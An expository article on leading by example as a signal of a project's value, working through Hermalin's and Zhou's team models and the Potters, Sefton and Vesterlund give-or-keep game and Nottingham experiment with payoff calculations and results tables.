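# Leading by example as a signal of a project's value

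## Why a leader who knows more is not simply believed

Leading by example means influencing people by acting first. One member of a group, the leader, makes a personal sacrifice to do something useful, and the others see it and each decide whether to do the same. She cannot order them to. In *Toward an Economic Theory of Leadership*, the economist Hermalin (1998) distinguished leadership from authority because people follow a leader by choice. He then asked how a leader gets sensible people to follow her when she has reasons to mislead them.

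Economists have since developed an answer based on information. A leader often knows better than her followers whether the work is worth doing. A head of department may know that a big client is about to sign, and a large donor may have gone through a charity's books. Her example can pass that knowledge on to people who would rightly have discounted her word. The reason to discount her word comes from an older problem, which is that a group can fail to pay for a worthwhile project even when nobody in it has private information.

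### Two people and a shared project

Economists call a project a public good when everyone in the group benefits from it, whoever paid for it, and one person's benefit doesn't reduce anyone else's. Clean air is the usual example. Menietti, Recalde and Vesterlund explain in *Charitable Giving in the Laboratory* that economists treat charity the same way because a donation benefits everyone who cares about the cause, including those who gave nothing.

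Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund (2007), in *Leading-by-example and signaling in voluntary contribution games*, work with about the smallest version possible. Two players have one unit of money each, and each either keeps it or gives it to a joint project. A unit kept is worth 1 to its owner. A unit given pays an amount m to both players, the giver included, and m is the marginal private return. If x stands for 1 when a player gives and 0 when that player keeps, each player earns 1 − x + m(x_L + x_F), where L is the leader and F the follower. With m at 0.75 the possible earnings are these:

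| | Follower gives | Follower keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader gives** | 1.50 each | leader 0.75, follower 1.75 |
| **Leader keeps** | leader 1.75, follower 0.75 | 1.00 each |

If the follower expects the leader to give, he earns 1.50 by giving too and 1.75 by keeping his unit. If he expects her to keep, he earns 0.75 by giving and 1 by keeping. Either way he is 0.25 better off keeping his unit, because each unit given returns only 0.75 to the giver. The leader reasons the same way about him, so both keep their units and earn 1 each, although they could have earned 1.50 each by giving.

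Free riding means benefiting from what others contribute while holding back one's own share. In a group of n people, members are tempted to free ride whenever m is between 1/n and 1. Giving loses the giver money because m is below 1, but the group as a whole gains from every unit given because m is above 1/n.

People free-ride less than this reasoning implies, at least at first. *Public Goods* (Ledyard 1993), a survey of the early experiments, describes a typical one. Four students get $5 each and can put any part of it into an envelope. The experimenter doubles the total and splits it equally, so each dollar returns 50 cents to its giver. Ledyard expected such groups to contribute between 40% and 60% of the amount that would be best for the group. People give less with practice. Menietti and his co-authors report a similar game in which 40 people played eleven rounds in changing groups of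 four, and the share of decisions to give nothing rose from 20% in the first round to 70% in the last.

<br>

They also point to a weakness in the design. Players cannot give less than nothing, so every mistake looks like generosity, and the experimenter cannot tell a kind player from a confused one.

### Why her word is worth little

The project is now equally likely to be poor, with a return of 0.25, or good, with a return of 1.25. The leader learns which it is, but the follower knows only the odds.

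On a poor project, each unit given yields only 0.50 to the pair together, so the money is better kept. On a good one, each unit returns more than one unit to the person who gave it, so both players would give if they knew the project was good. The follower doesn't know, and because his average return on a unit given is 0.75, less than the 1 he gets by keeping it, he keeps his money. When the project is good, the leader therefore gives alone and earns 1.25, while the follower earns 2.25. If he had also given, both would have earned 2.50, so both would want him to know the truth.

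The follower has no reason to believe the leader when she tells him the project is good, because she would say so either way. If he believed her, he would contribute, which would add 1.25 to her earnings on a good project and 0.25 on a poor one. On the poor project, she would keep her own unit and collect 0.25 from his, while he would end up with 0.25 instead of 1. He can work this out, so her praise doesn't change his estimate of the odds that the project is good.

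Economists call a statement of this kind cheap talk, meaning that the speaker gives up nothing by making it, whether it is true or false. Cheap talk can still be informative. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) describes a firm that wants to give a new employee, Sally, a demanding job if she is able and an easier one if she is not. If Sally would be miserable in the wrong job, she says how able she is and the firm can believe her. But if the demanding job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability, she claims to be able either way. The firm then learns nothing from her claim and offers everyone the easier job as the safer choice. An able Sally is worse off as a result, much like the leader with a good project.

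Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, gives the general rule. If speakers with different information all rank the listener's possible responses in the same order, talk cannot change what the listener does. A leader asking for contributions is in that position, since she always prefers more from others to less. (The rule sets aside cases of indifference. If a poor project returned exactly zero, she would gain nothing from his unit and have no motive to lie, so honest talk could survive. With any return above zero, however small, the motive is back.)

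Followers can still learn something from a leader's vague statements if she is tempted to exaggerate only a little. Farrell and Rabin also concede that people seem to lie less, and doubt each other less, than game theory predicts. And a leader who works with the same followers for years can build a reputation for accuracy that she would not want to lose by exaggerating the value of one poor project.

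If the leader could prove what she knows, the problem would disappear. She would show her evidence whenever the project was good, and the follower would learn to treat a failure to show it as bad news. Sobel describes this unravelling for any number of grades of quality. The sender with the best news reveals it, which gives the sender with the next best news reason to do the same, and so on down. The problem remains where the leader's knowledge is a matter of judgement or experience, or where she cannot show the evidence to outsiders.

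### An act that would not pay a liar

Weber (2015), in *The Economics of Effective Leadership*, gives the everyday example of a boss who spends the weekend at the office. She gives up nothing by telling her staff that a project matters, but she would be unlikely to give up her weekend for one she knew to be hopeless.

The same holds in the two-player game once the leader moves first and the follower sees what she did. If the project is poor and she gives to fool him, she ends with 0.50 even if he copies her, because each of the two units returns 0.25 to her. She would have had 1 by keeping her unit. So she gives when the project is good and keeps her unit when it is poor. A follower who sees her give can conclude that the return is 1.25, so giving is in his own interest.

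The leader's gift is informative because what she gains or loses by it depends on the project's quality. Her unit comes back to her at the project's own rate, so giving it away loses her 0.75 on a poor project and earns her 0.25 on a good one. An action that reveals what the sender knows, because it would not pay her if the facts were otherwise, is called a costly signal. The name is a little misleading here, because an honest leader makes a profit and the cost falls on one who gives to a poor project to make it look good.

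The standard example of signaling is Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), in which employers cannot see which applicants are able, but schooling is easier for those who are. In his numbers, able workers produce 2 and the others 1, and a given amount of schooling costs able workers half as much. If employers pay the higher wage only above a suitable level of schooling, only able workers choose to reach that level. Sobel points out that such signals tend to be wasteful, because most senders spend more on them than they would if everyone knew the facts. That objection applies only partly to a leader's contribution, since the money goes into the project she is vouching for.

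Game theorists call a stable outcome of such a situation a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. It consists of a plan of action for each player and what each believes at every point, such that no player could do better by changing their own plan and the beliefs fit the plans. For example, if only leaders with good projects give, a follower who sees a gift must believe that the project is good. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence, determines his belief whenever he sees a move that the plans allow for. Theorists have proposed several rules for what he should believe after a move that nobody was supposed to make, because Bayes' rule doesn't cover that case.

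The outcome with returns of 0.25 and 1.25 is a separating equilibrium. Leaders who know different things act differently, so the follower can infer what the leader knows from what the leader does. In a pooling equilibrium, leaders act the same way whatever they know, so the follower learns nothing from their actions.

Changing the returns can produce pooling, where the leader gives whether the project is good or poor. Suppose the poor return is 0.60 and the good one 1.50, again with even odds, and the follower would take a refusal to give as a sign of the poor project. A leader with a poor project earns 1.20 if she gives and he copies her, against 1 if both keep, so she gives too. The follower copies her because the average return of 1.05 is just above 1, and he would have given on those odds without seeing her choice.

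Other equilibria fall between these extremes, in which the leader's act narrows down the project's possible value without revealing it exactly. Many signalling games also have several equilibria. Spence's has infinitely many, one for each level of schooling that could work as a signal. An equilibrium therefore describes one way people could consistently behave, which isn't enough to predict what they will do.

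### Copying without learning anything

Followers might copy a leader for reasons unrelated to what she knows. The main alternative explanation is reciprocity, which means answering a generous act with another for its own sake. A follower may see the leader's gift as a kindness and give in return, or see her refusal to give as a slight and refuse in turn. Even a purely selfish leader has reason to give if she expects this.

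A dislike of unequal payoffs, which economists call inequality aversion, can have the same effect. Potters and his colleagues apply Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt's formula for it to the game in which both players know the return is 0.75. If the leader gives and the follower keeps, the follower has 1.75 and the leader has 0.75, a gap of one unit. If each unit of that gap lowers the follower's satisfaction by β, keeping is worth 1.75 − β to him and copying is worth 1.50, so he copies if β is at least 0.25.

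The order of moves matters a lot to people who dislike inequality. When both choose at the same time, both giving is stable only if each has a β of at least 0.25. Both keeping is also stable, so they may well both keep. When the leader goes first and the follower sees her choice, only his β matters. She gives because she foresees that he will copy her, even if she does not mind inequality herself.

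When a follower copies a leader's gift, an observer cannot tell whether the follower learned something about the project's value, felt he owed the leader or disliked coming out ahead of the leader. One way to separate these explanations is to tell everyone the project's return beforehand. The leader then has nothing to reveal, so any copying that remains must have another cause.

Hermalin had circulated his theory of leading by example in teams by 1996. In 2003, Lise Vesterlund published a related model of charitable fundraising, in which an early donor knows more than later ones. In 2007, Potters and colleagues reported a laboratory experiment comparing leaders who knew more than their followers with leaders who did not. The same question arises for companies that build advanced AI systems. A developer may learn things about the dangers of its own system that rivals cannot check, and it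 has commercial reasons to slant what it tells them. If it then adopts a safety measure that delays its product or reduces its sales, rivals might be able to infer what it knows, but whether they can is an open question.

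## How a leader's effort reveals what she knows

In the game with returns of 0.25 and 1.25, the leader could only give her unit or keep it, so her choice could only show whether the project was good or poor. Most leaders decide how much to do, and most projects can be worth anything from very little to a great deal. Hermalin built his 1998 model for that situation. The leader knows exactly how productive the team's work will be and chooses how hard to work, and the followers infer the productivity from her effort. A less obvious result is that a team can be better off when only the leader knows the project's value than when everyone does.

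Zhou (2012), in *Essays on Microeconomics*, a Berkeley dissertation that Hermalin helped to supervise, gives a version with three workers that needs only simple algebra. Each worker chooses an effort x, and the team's output is θ(x₁ + x₂ + x₃). The Greek letter θ (theta) stands for the state, meaning what one unit of effort is worth to the team. It can take any value from zero upwards. The workers split the output equally, and each bears the cost of his or her own effort, x²/2. Worker 1, for example, ends up with

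(θ/3)(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − x₁²/2.

The burden of work grows with the square of effort, so each extra unit is more tiring than the last. At effort level x, a small increase in effort adds to the burden at a rate of x per unit. A sensible worker therefore adds effort until x equals what another unit brings in.

### When everyone knows the value

Each extra unit of effort produces θ, and the worker who supplies it receives a third of that. If all three workers know θ, each therefore works θ/3, whatever the others do, because their efforts simply add together. When θ is 3, for example, each works 1 and the team produces 9. Each worker receives 3 and bears an effort cost of 0.5, which leaves 2.5, or 7.5 for the three together. For any θ, the total is 5θ²/6.

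The three workers could do much better if each exerted effort θ, which is what a unit of effort is worth to the whole team. Their total payoff would then be 3θ²/2. With θ at 3, each would exert an effort of 3 and receive a payoff of 4.5. No division of the output achieves this, because each worker would have to receive the full value of the last unit he or she produced, and the three have only one output to divide. This is the free-riding problem again, except that everyone now does some work, though less than would be best for the team.

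### What she would announce

Now suppose that only the leader knows θ, and that the followers believe any value she announces. If she announces a, each follower works a/3. Her share of what the two followers produce is (θ/3)(2a/3), or 2θa/9, so she gains another 2θ/9 for every unit she adds to the announcement, without any extra effort. The true θ affects how much she gains by exaggerating, but she always gains. Hermalin (2014), in *At the Helm, Kirk or Spock?*, a later draft on charismatic leaders, concludes that she would claim the highest possible value whatever the truth.

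When θ is 3, a leader could announce 6. If her followers believed her, each would work 2 while she worked 1, and she would earn 4.5 instead of the 2.5 she gets by telling the truth. The followers would gain too, each earning 3 instead of 2.5, because both work too little when she tells the truth and the lie would move them to a better level of effort. They would be worse off only if she claimed more than 9. But they disregard her announcement because it is cheap talk.

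The followers then have to go by the average value of θ, and the team pays for their ignorance. Suppose θ is equally likely to be 1 or 5. A follower who knows only the average works 1 every time, and on average his effort adds 2.5 to the team's total. If he knew θ, he would work a third of a unit when it was 1 and five thirds when it was 5, and he would add about 3.6. (In this model the loss per follower is always 5/18 of the variance of θ, so ignorance costs most where projects differ most.)

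### What her effort tells them

Suppose instead that the leader works first and the followers see how hard she works. If they expect a leader's effort to be two thirds of θ, they infer from an effort of x that θ is 3x/2. Each follower then works a third of that, which is x/2.

The leader can foresee this. Each unit of effort she puts in draws half a unit from each follower, so the team's total effort goes up by two units. Her payoff is

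(θ/3)(x + x/2 + x/2) − x²/2 = (2θ/3)x − x²/2.

At effort x, another unit of effort brings the leader 2θ/3 and costs her x, so she chooses x = 2θ/3. The followers assumed she would, so they infer θ correctly. This is a separating equilibrium because each value of θ leads to a different effort.

If the followers expected anything else, she would not do what they expected. Suppose they expected her to work θ/3, as she would if they all knew θ. They would then take an effort of 1 to mean that θ is 3, and each would match her effort. Each unit she put in would raise the team's total effort by three units, so she would work θ. If θ were 3, she would work 3, and they would conclude that it was 9. If they instead expected her to work θ, they would respond so weakly that she would work only 5θ/9, and they would underestimate the project. Their expectation matches her best reply only when they expect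 her to work 2θ/3. This is the team's only separating equilibrium, and Zhou considers no other kind.

The leader's effort convinces the followers because a leader with a less valuable project would be worse off copying it. A leader whose project has a θ of 1.5 is supposed to work 1, which leaves her with 0.5. If she works 2 to pass her project off as a 3, the followers work 1 each, and the team produces 6. Her share is 2, but her effort costs her 2, so she is left with nothing. A leader whose θ really is 3 bears the same cost for working 2, but each unit of work is worth twice as much to her.

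### Who pays for it

These are the results for θ = 3:

| | Leader's effort | Each follower's effort | Leader's payoff | Each follower's payoff | Team total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Everyone knows θ** | 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| **Only the leader knows, and she works first** | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3.5 | 9 |
| **Best for the team** | 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 13.5 |

For any θ, the team's total payoff is θ² when the leader works first and 5θ²/6 when everyone knows θ from the start. The followers know θ when they choose in both cases, so they work equally hard, and the whole gain comes from the leader's additional effort. When θ is 3, she works one unit more, which produces 3 and costs her 1.5. Each of the three members gets 1 of the 3, so each follower gains 1 and the leader loses 0.5.

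The leader would prefer to work 1 and have the others know that θ is 3. But they would take an effort of 1 to mean that θ is 1.5 and work half a unit each, leaving her with a payoff of only 1.5. Their suspicion forces her to work harder than she would like, and the team gains from it. Wallis, Dollery and Ho (2002), in *Leadership and Economic Theory*, quote Hermalin's own explanation that free riding leaves effort too low, so anything that induces more effort helps.

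Zhou asks why anyone would want to lead on these terms, and answers that the team can pay the leader a fixed sum. If each follower paid her 0.5, each of the three would have 3, compared with 2.5 if everyone knew θ. The payment doesn't change how hard anyone works, because it depends on neither effort nor output. But the team would have to agree on the sum before the leader learned θ, so it could not vary with θ.

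Even without such a payment, she may prefer leading to saying nothing. Suppose θ is 3 and the followers, who see nothing, assume it is the average, 2. They work two thirds of a unit each, and she earns about 1.83, less than the 2 she gets by working in front of them. She earns more by working in the open whenever θ is more than a third above what the followers would otherwise assume.

Leaders with worse projects would rather hide their effort, but followers can infer something from the hiding. Suppose all values of θ up to some ceiling are equally likely, and only leaders with θ below some level t work out of sight. Followers who can't see their leader then expect θ to be t/2 on average, so any hidden leader with θ above 2t/3 does better to work in view. When these leaders come into view, the average θ among those still hidden falls, which brings out the best of them too, until none has reason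 to hide. Sobel described the same unravelling for provable evidence.

How much harder the leader must work to be believed depends on how tempting it would be to lie. Wallis and colleagues describe Hermalin's simpler case, in which the project's value, θ, can take only two values, and followers believe it is the higher one only if the leader works harder than she would if everyone knew. Suppose the two values are 3 and 2. A leader whose project is worth 2 earns about 1.11 if the followers know its value. If a leader whose project is worth 3 chose an effort of only 1, the other leader would copy her, and the followers would learn nothing. Copying no longer benefits the other leader at an effort of about 1.61, so the leader with the better project works that much. She gives up less than she does when θ can take any value, because she has to deter only one type of leader from copying her.

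If the lower value is 0.6 or less, a leader with that value would not copy even an effort of 1. A leader whose project has a value of 3 can therefore work 1, as she would if everyone knew the value, and the followers will believe her. The team's total is then the same as under full information. Keeping the value from the followers raises the total only when a leader with the lower value would be tempted to deceive them by working 1.

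### The general condition

None of this depends on three workers, equal shares or a cost of x²/2. Zhou gives a condition for any cost function c that rises at an increasing rate, any number of followers and any division of the output. If the leader's share is s, her effort x_L satisfies

sθ · (1 + Σ x_j′(θ)/x_L′(θ)) = c′(x_L(θ)),

where the sum runs over the followers j.

The right-hand side is the leader's marginal cost of effort. The left-hand side is sθ, her share of what a unit of anyone's effort produces, times the total effort added when she works one unit more. In the brackets, the 1 is her own extra unit and the sum is what the followers add in response.

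The two slopes in the sum determine how strongly the followers respond. The leader works x_L′(θ) harder when θ is one unit higher, and follower j works x_j′(θ) harder when he believes θ is one unit higher. If the leader works slightly more, the followers raise their estimate of θ by the increase divided by x_L′(θ), and follower j raises his effort by x_j′(θ) times the change in his estimate. In the team of three, the leader's slope is 2/3 and each follower's is 1/3, so each follower adds half a unit of effort for each extra unit from the leader. The brackets then come to 2, and the leader's reward per unit of effort is 2θ/3, as before.

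The sum is always positive when she has followers and θ is above zero, so she works harder than she would if everyone knew θ. Her effort is still limited, because the more steeply leaders' effort rises with θ, the less an additional unit of effort raises the followers' estimate of θ, and the less she gains from it. The condition doesn't depend on how likely each value of θ was beforehand, because the followers know θ exactly by the time they choose their own effort.

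In a larger team, the leader works harder relative to each follower and loses a larger share of the payoff she would get if everyone knew θ. If all members have equal shares and the cost of effort x is x²/2, a leader works twice as hard as a follower in a team of three, three times as hard in a team of seven, and four times as hard in a team of thirteen. She loses a fifth of that payoff in the team of three and almost a third in the team of seven.

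In larger teams, the leader's example also closes a smaller share of the gap between what the team achieves when everyone knows θ and the best it could do, because only she works harder. The share is a quarter in the team of three and about 8% in the team of seven.

### Dividing the output

The team can change how hard people work by changing their shares. Zhou reports that Hermalin solved for the best division in a team with one leader and any number of followers, in which every follower receives the same share. The leader's share depends on the size of the team.

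In the team of three, the leader should get a smaller share of the output than each follower. Applying Zhou's formula for effort gives her about 21.5% and each follower about 39%. She has a motive to work that the followers lack, because her effort influences theirs. With equal shares, she works 0.67θ and each follower works 0.33θ. Effort becomes more tiring as a person does more of it, so the team gains by moving some of the work to the followers. With the unequal shares, she works about 0.53θ and each follower about 0.39θ.

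The team's total rises by only about 2%, from θ² to 1.02θ². When θ is 3, the leader's payoff falls from 2 to about 1.27, while each follower's rises from 3.5 to almost 4. A team that adopted this division would therefore have even more reason to pay its leader a fixed sum.

In a team of seven or more, the leader should instead get a larger share than each follower. Each follower's share is so small that increasing it hardly changes his effort, whereas a larger share for the leader also increases what she gains from the effort she draws out of the others. As the team grows, her best share levels off near 13%. She never works more than θ, the level that is best for the team, however the members divide the output.

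### Giving something up instead

Hermalin also proposed a device he called leading by sacrifice. The followers see the leader give up part of what she would earn, and then everybody works at the same time. Wallis and colleagues quote his examples of a leader who promises the team a big party or more holiday when the project ends, or who buys pizza and coffee for people working in the evenings.

A sacrifice can work for the same reason that effort does, because the followers' work is worth more to a leader whose project is better. By the earlier arithmetic, persuading the followers in the team of three that θ is one unit higher earns her 2θ/9. To keep her honest, the sacrifice has to rise by that amount for each unit of θ she claims, and a sacrifice of θ²/9 does so. If θ is 3, she gives up 1 and ends up with 1.5, whereas claiming 4.5 would mean giving up 2.25 and ending up with 1.25.

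So the leader ends up with 1.5 if she sacrifices, compared with 2 if she works first. If she gives her 1 to the followers, each of them ends up with 3, and the team's total is 7.5, the same as if everyone had known θ from the start. The gift only moves money within the team, which is why Hermalin found, as Wallis and his co-authors report, that the sacrifice itself has no direct effect on welfare. The followers learn θ, but nobody works harder than they would under full information. If she threw the money away, the total would drop to 6.5.

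Leading by example is therefore better for both her and the team whenever the followers can see her work. Sacrifice could still be useful when they can't, for instance when she works in another office or on a part of the project they don't understand. But its record in the laboratory is weak. In *Leadership by Signaling in Teams*, Meidinger and Villeval (2002) found that leaders did not use sacrifice truthfully when the money went to the follower.

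### What has to be true for this to work

Hermalin and Zhou both simplify output to the sum of the workers' efforts, so one worker's effort doesn't affect how productive another's is. They choose this form so that the results can come only from information. If everyone on such a team knew θ, it would make no difference who went first.

Other ways of combining people's efforts into output would introduce other motives. Where one person's work makes the next person's less necessary, a leader who goes first can do less and leave the rest to her followers, which works against the result. Where people's efforts reinforce each other, followers would respond to a hard-working leader even if she knew no more than they did.

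The model also limits what the team can write into a contract. As Wallis and colleagues set it out, pay can depend on total output and on anything the leader announces, but not on θ itself or on how hard each person worked, and the team fixes its contracts before she learns θ. A later paper on the same problem, *How to share it out* (2017), lets the team see a rough ranking of who worked hardest. Sharing the output partly according to that ranking can make both the leader's announcements truthful and everyone's effort efficient. The argument for leading by example is therefore strongest in teams that can't compare members' efforts even roughly, or can't tie pay to the comparison.

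The state θ that the leader knows about must also determine what the followers get, because followers who cared about some other feature of the project would learn little from her effort. The followers must also know her share of the output and how tiring she finds the work, because they use both to infer θ from her effort. Suppose she finds the work only half as tiring as they think. If θ were 3, she would choose an effort of 4 instead of 2, and the followers, applying their usual rule, would conclude that θ was 6. An outsider has the same difficulty judging a project by the effort of someone who loves her job.

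The model also assumes a single leader whom every follower sees directly. Zhou's contribution was to relax this by allowing several leaders, or chains in which each worker sees only the person before. With two leaders, the outcome depends on what a follower believes when the leaders' efforts point to different values for the project.

Finally, the followers respond only to information. Wallis and colleagues object that this leaves out much of what leaders do. Hermalin cited Martin Luther King Jr. walking at the head of civil rights marches as a case of leading by example, and they reply that King's speeches surely moved some of his followers too.

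In Hermalin's 2014 draft, some followers respond to an emotional appeal and others reason as before. Under certain assumptions, the leader makes an emotional appeal when the project's value, θ, is below some cutoff and leads by example when it is above. A more charismatic leader has a higher cutoff, so she leads by example less often. When she does, she works less hard than a less charismatic leader would on the same project. Followers who reason still learn something from the appeal, since they know she makes one when the project is weaker.

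## A give-or-keep version of the game and its laboratory test

In Hermalin's model, the followers learn exactly what the leader knows, and the team gains only because she works harder. Potters and colleagues based their experiment on a simpler game, in which the leader either gives one unit of money or keeps it. The follower learns less from her choice than he would from a freely chosen level of effort, and he gives more as a result.

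The payoffs are the same as in the earlier two-player game, except that the marginal private return m is now 0, 0.75 or 1.5 with equal probability.

If the project's value is 0, a unit given to it is lost. If the value is 0.75, the players face the free-riding problem from the first section. If it is 1.5, a player who gives a unit makes a profit of half a unit, so each player wants to give even if the other does not.

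### Who gives

If both players know m (full information), they both give when m is 1.5 and both keep their units when m is 0 or 0.75. Letting the follower see the leader's choice makes no difference, because when m is 0.75 he still does better by keeping his unit.

Under asymmetric information, only the leader knows m. If the follower can't see her choice, he can judge only by the average return of 0.75, so he keeps his unit. She can't influence him, so she gives only when m is 1.5. The pair does worse than under full information because he now keeps his unit even when m is 1.5.

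The outcome changes when the follower sees the leader's choice before making his own. A leader with a worthless project never gives, because she would lose her unit and gain nothing from his. So a follower who sees her keep her unit knows the project may be worthless. Even if leaders with better projects sometimes keep their units too, the average return when a leader keeps her unit can't be higher than 0.75, so he keeps his own.

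A leader whose return is 1.5 can therefore expect the follower to give nothing if she refuses. She gives, since giving her unit is profitable even if he keeps his. If leaders whose return is 0.75 also give, the average return when a leader gives is halfway between 0.75 and 1.5, or 1.125. If they don't, it is 1.5. Both are above 1, so the follower does better by copying a leader who gives. A leader whose return is 0.75 can predict this. She gives too, because she earns 1.50 if he copies her and 1 if both keep their units.

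This reasoning leaves only one perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which the leader gives when the value is 0.75 or 1.5 and the follower copies her. The leader sometimes gives and sometimes keeps in this equilibrium, so it requires no assumption about what the follower would believe after an unexpected move.

The leader can gain from giving even if she isn't certain that the follower will copy her. When the return is 0.75, giving a unit costs her 0.25, and a unit from him brings her 0.75. She gains on average if her gift raises his probability of giving by more than about 33 percentage points.

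When the follower copies the leader, her decision to give puts two units into the project instead of none, so she earns 2m instead of 1. She therefore gives whenever m is above one half, which is also when the pair is better off if both give.

### Better off not knowing

A follower who sees a gift can't tell whether the return is 0.75 or 1.5. He gains 0.50 by copying if it is 1.5 and loses 0.25 if it is 0.75, so on average he gains 0.125. If he knew the return was 0.75, he would keep his unit. The leader would foresee that and keep hers, and each would end up with 1 instead of the 1.50 they get when both give.

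So the follower also benefits from not knowing the project's value. In Weber's version of the game, a boss who spends the weekend at the office can get her staff to come in for a moderately useful weekend only if they think it might be a very productive one. Weber concludes that a leader can sometimes do better by limiting what she tells her followers.

The follower's ignorance helps only if the leader can rely on him to stay ignorant. After seeing her give, he would like to learn the return so that he can keep his unit if the return is 0.75. Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund (2001), in *Why Announce Leadership Contributions?*, a discussion paper on the same experiment, asked whether he would pay to learn it. In their calculation, each player can learn the return by giving up part of his or her unit. A follower who has seen a gift and pays 0.1 has 0.9 left, which he gives if the return is 1.5,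 earning 1.35, and keeps if it is 0.75. He averages 1.125, the same as if he gave his whole unit without learning the return, so he won't pay more than 0.1.

The leader is willing to pay up to 0.25 for the information, because she has no one else's example to follow. If it costs between 0.1 and 0.25, she buys it and the follower relies on her. Above 0.25, she would do better to skip the research, give as much as an informed leader would, and let the follower think she had done it.

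Sobel's unravelling argument, in which leaders with the best news prove it and so reveal that the others have worse news, does not apply in this equilibrium. A leader whose return is 1.5 gains nothing by proving it, because the follower copies her anyway, and a leader whose return is 0.75 prefers that the follower not know it.

Komai, Stegeman and Hermalin (2007) gave a more general account of such leaders in *Leadership and Information*. Their leader has no special talent or authority, only access to information that the others lack, and her action reveals part of it. In many cases the group then reaches the first best, the outcome with the highest total payoff, although every member has a reason to free ride. This is possible only because her action does not reveal all of her information.

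Komai and her co-authors restricted each person to two choices, much as in the give-or-keep game. *Leading the Ignorant* (Komai 2007) dropped that restriction and let people contribute any amount. The followers see whether the leader endorses the project but not how much she contributes. She loses some of her reputation if she endorses a poor project, and the worse the project, the more she loses.

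The leader endorses every project above a certain quality. That cutoff is below the quality at which informed followers would start to contribute, so the group supports some projects that it would otherwise abandon. Komai doesn't claim that the followers give more in total. They each give the amount that suits an average endorsed project, so they give less to the very best projects than they would if they knew how good those projects were.

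The argument also requires the leader to want what an average follower wants. Komai notes that a leader with different interests could use the followers' ignorance to draw them into a project that harms them. Her example is the Iraq war, which she argues the American public would have avoided if fully informed.

### When the best projects are less good

The follower copies gifts made at a return of 0.75 only because projects with a return of 1.5 make up for them. Suppose the best return were 1.2 instead and everything else stayed the same, a case Potters and colleagues did not work through. If leaders gave at both 0.75 and 1.2, the average return behind a gift would be 0.975, and the follower would do better to keep his unit. But if he never copied, leaders would give only at 1.2, and then he should copy.

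In equilibrium, both players act partly at random. When the project returns 0.75, the leader gives four times in five, and the follower copies one gift in three. Out of every nine gifts, five then come from projects that return 1.2 and four from projects that return 0.75. The average return behind a gift is therefore exactly 1, so the follower does equally well by copying or keeping. The leader also does equally well either way when the project returns 0.75, because her own gift returns 0.75 to her and the one-in-three chance that he copies her adds an average of 0.25, which together equal the unit she could have kept.

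The pair's average earnings in each case are as follows:

| | Best return 1.5 | Best return 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Only the leader knows m, and the follower can't see her choice** | 2.67 | 2.47 |
| **Only the leader knows m, and the follower sees her choice** | 3.67 | 2.80 |
| **Both know m** | 3.33 | 2.93 |
| **Best for the pair** | 3.67 | 3.27 |

At 1.2, the pair still earns more if the follower can see the leader's choice than if he can't. But it would now earn even more if both players knew the return, because the follower ignores two out of three gifts, including those to the best projects.

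Potters and colleagues (2001) give general conditions under which the leader's example helps, assuming that the follower would keep his unit if he knew nothing about the return. The example produces the best outcome for the pair if the average return among all projects worth doing together is at least 1. It produces some improvement if there is any chance of a return above 1.

If the middle value is 0.75 and the odds are even, the best return must be at least 1.25 to meet the stricter condition. If the best return is 1.5, projects at 0.75 can be up to twice as common as the best ones before the follower stops copying every gift. In Zhou's model the odds made no difference, because the followers could infer the exact value from the leader's effort.

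Larger groups make the condition harder to meet. Suppose the three returns are 0.3, 0.75 and 1.5. In a pair, a leader at 0.3 keeps her unit, because she would get back only 0.6 even if the follower copied her. In a group of four, she would get back 1.2 if the others all copied her, so she would give. Leaders would then give to every project, so followers would learn nothing from a gift, and the average return of 0.85 would be too low for them to give.

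Komai and Stegeman (2010), in *Leadership based on asymmetric information*, reached a similar conclusion in a broader model. They found that followers in a large organization are more likely to stop believing the leader, and that they then ignore her and the group does very badly. One of their remedies is a leader who gives up more by acting. In the game with a best return of 1.2, for example, suppose the leader's unit is worth 1.6 to her if she keeps it. She would no longer give at 0.75, where she could get back at most 1.50, but she would give at 1.2 if the follower copied her, because she would get back 2.40. The follower could then safely copy every gift.

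### The experiment in Nottingham

Potters and colleagues ran the three-value game with 192 undergraduates at the University of Nottingham, in sixteen sessions of twelve people. Half of each session were leaders and half were followers, and they kept those roles for 18 rounds. The instructions called them first movers and second movers and called the choices A and B, so the wording did not suggest leadership or charity. Choosing A earned a player 40 pence, while choosing B added 0, 30 or 60 pence to the earnings of both players. Everyone knew that the three amounts were equally likely.

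The players never learned who their partners were. They changed partners every round and met the same person at most three times, which left little room for building a reputation. After each round, both players saw the return, the choices and the earnings. Players earned £11.52 on average for less than an hour's work.

The leader always knew the return and chose first. The treatments differed only in what the follower knew when he chose. Under full information he knew the return, and under asymmetric information he knew only the odds. In sequential play he saw the leader's choice, and in simultaneous play he did not. Combining these gave four treatments, each with four sessions and 48 people.

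The full-information treatments separate signalling from other reasons for copying the leader. If followers were returning a kindness or disliked unequal earnings, seeing the leader's choice should raise their contributions whether or not they knew the project's return. If they were treating the choice as a signal of the return, seeing it should raise their contributions only when they did not know the return.

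The experimenters drew the returns once and used the same sequence in every session, so no treatment had luckier draws than another. Each session had 108 pairings, with a return of 0 in 34 of them, 0.75 in 39 and 1.5 in 35. The players in a session could contribute at most 216 units, and contributing 148 would have maximized their combined earnings.

| | Only leader knows, simultaneous | Only leader knows, sequential | Both know, simultaneous | Both know, sequential |
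|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Units given per session** | 76.75 | 117.25 | 86.50 | 80.75 |
| **Units predicted** | 35 | 148 | 70 | 70 |
| **Leaders giving at 0.75** | 15% | 75% | 16% | 27% |
| **Followers giving at 0.75** | 29% | 64% | 27% | 9% |
| **Average earnings, leader plus follower** | £20.43 | £24.01 | £24.00 | £23.72 |

### When only the leader knew

Contributions were about 50% higher when followers could see the leader's choice. Potters and colleagues treated each session as one observation, a cautious approach because people in the same session affect one another. Contributions in each of the four sequential sessions were higher than in any of the four simultaneous ones. If seeing the leader's choice made no difference, this result would occur by chance one time in 70.

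Leaders' behaviour changed mostly at the middle return, 0.75, where they gave 15% of the time when the follower couldn't see their choice and 75% of the time when he could. In both treatments, they almost never gave at a return of 0 and almost always gave at 1.5.

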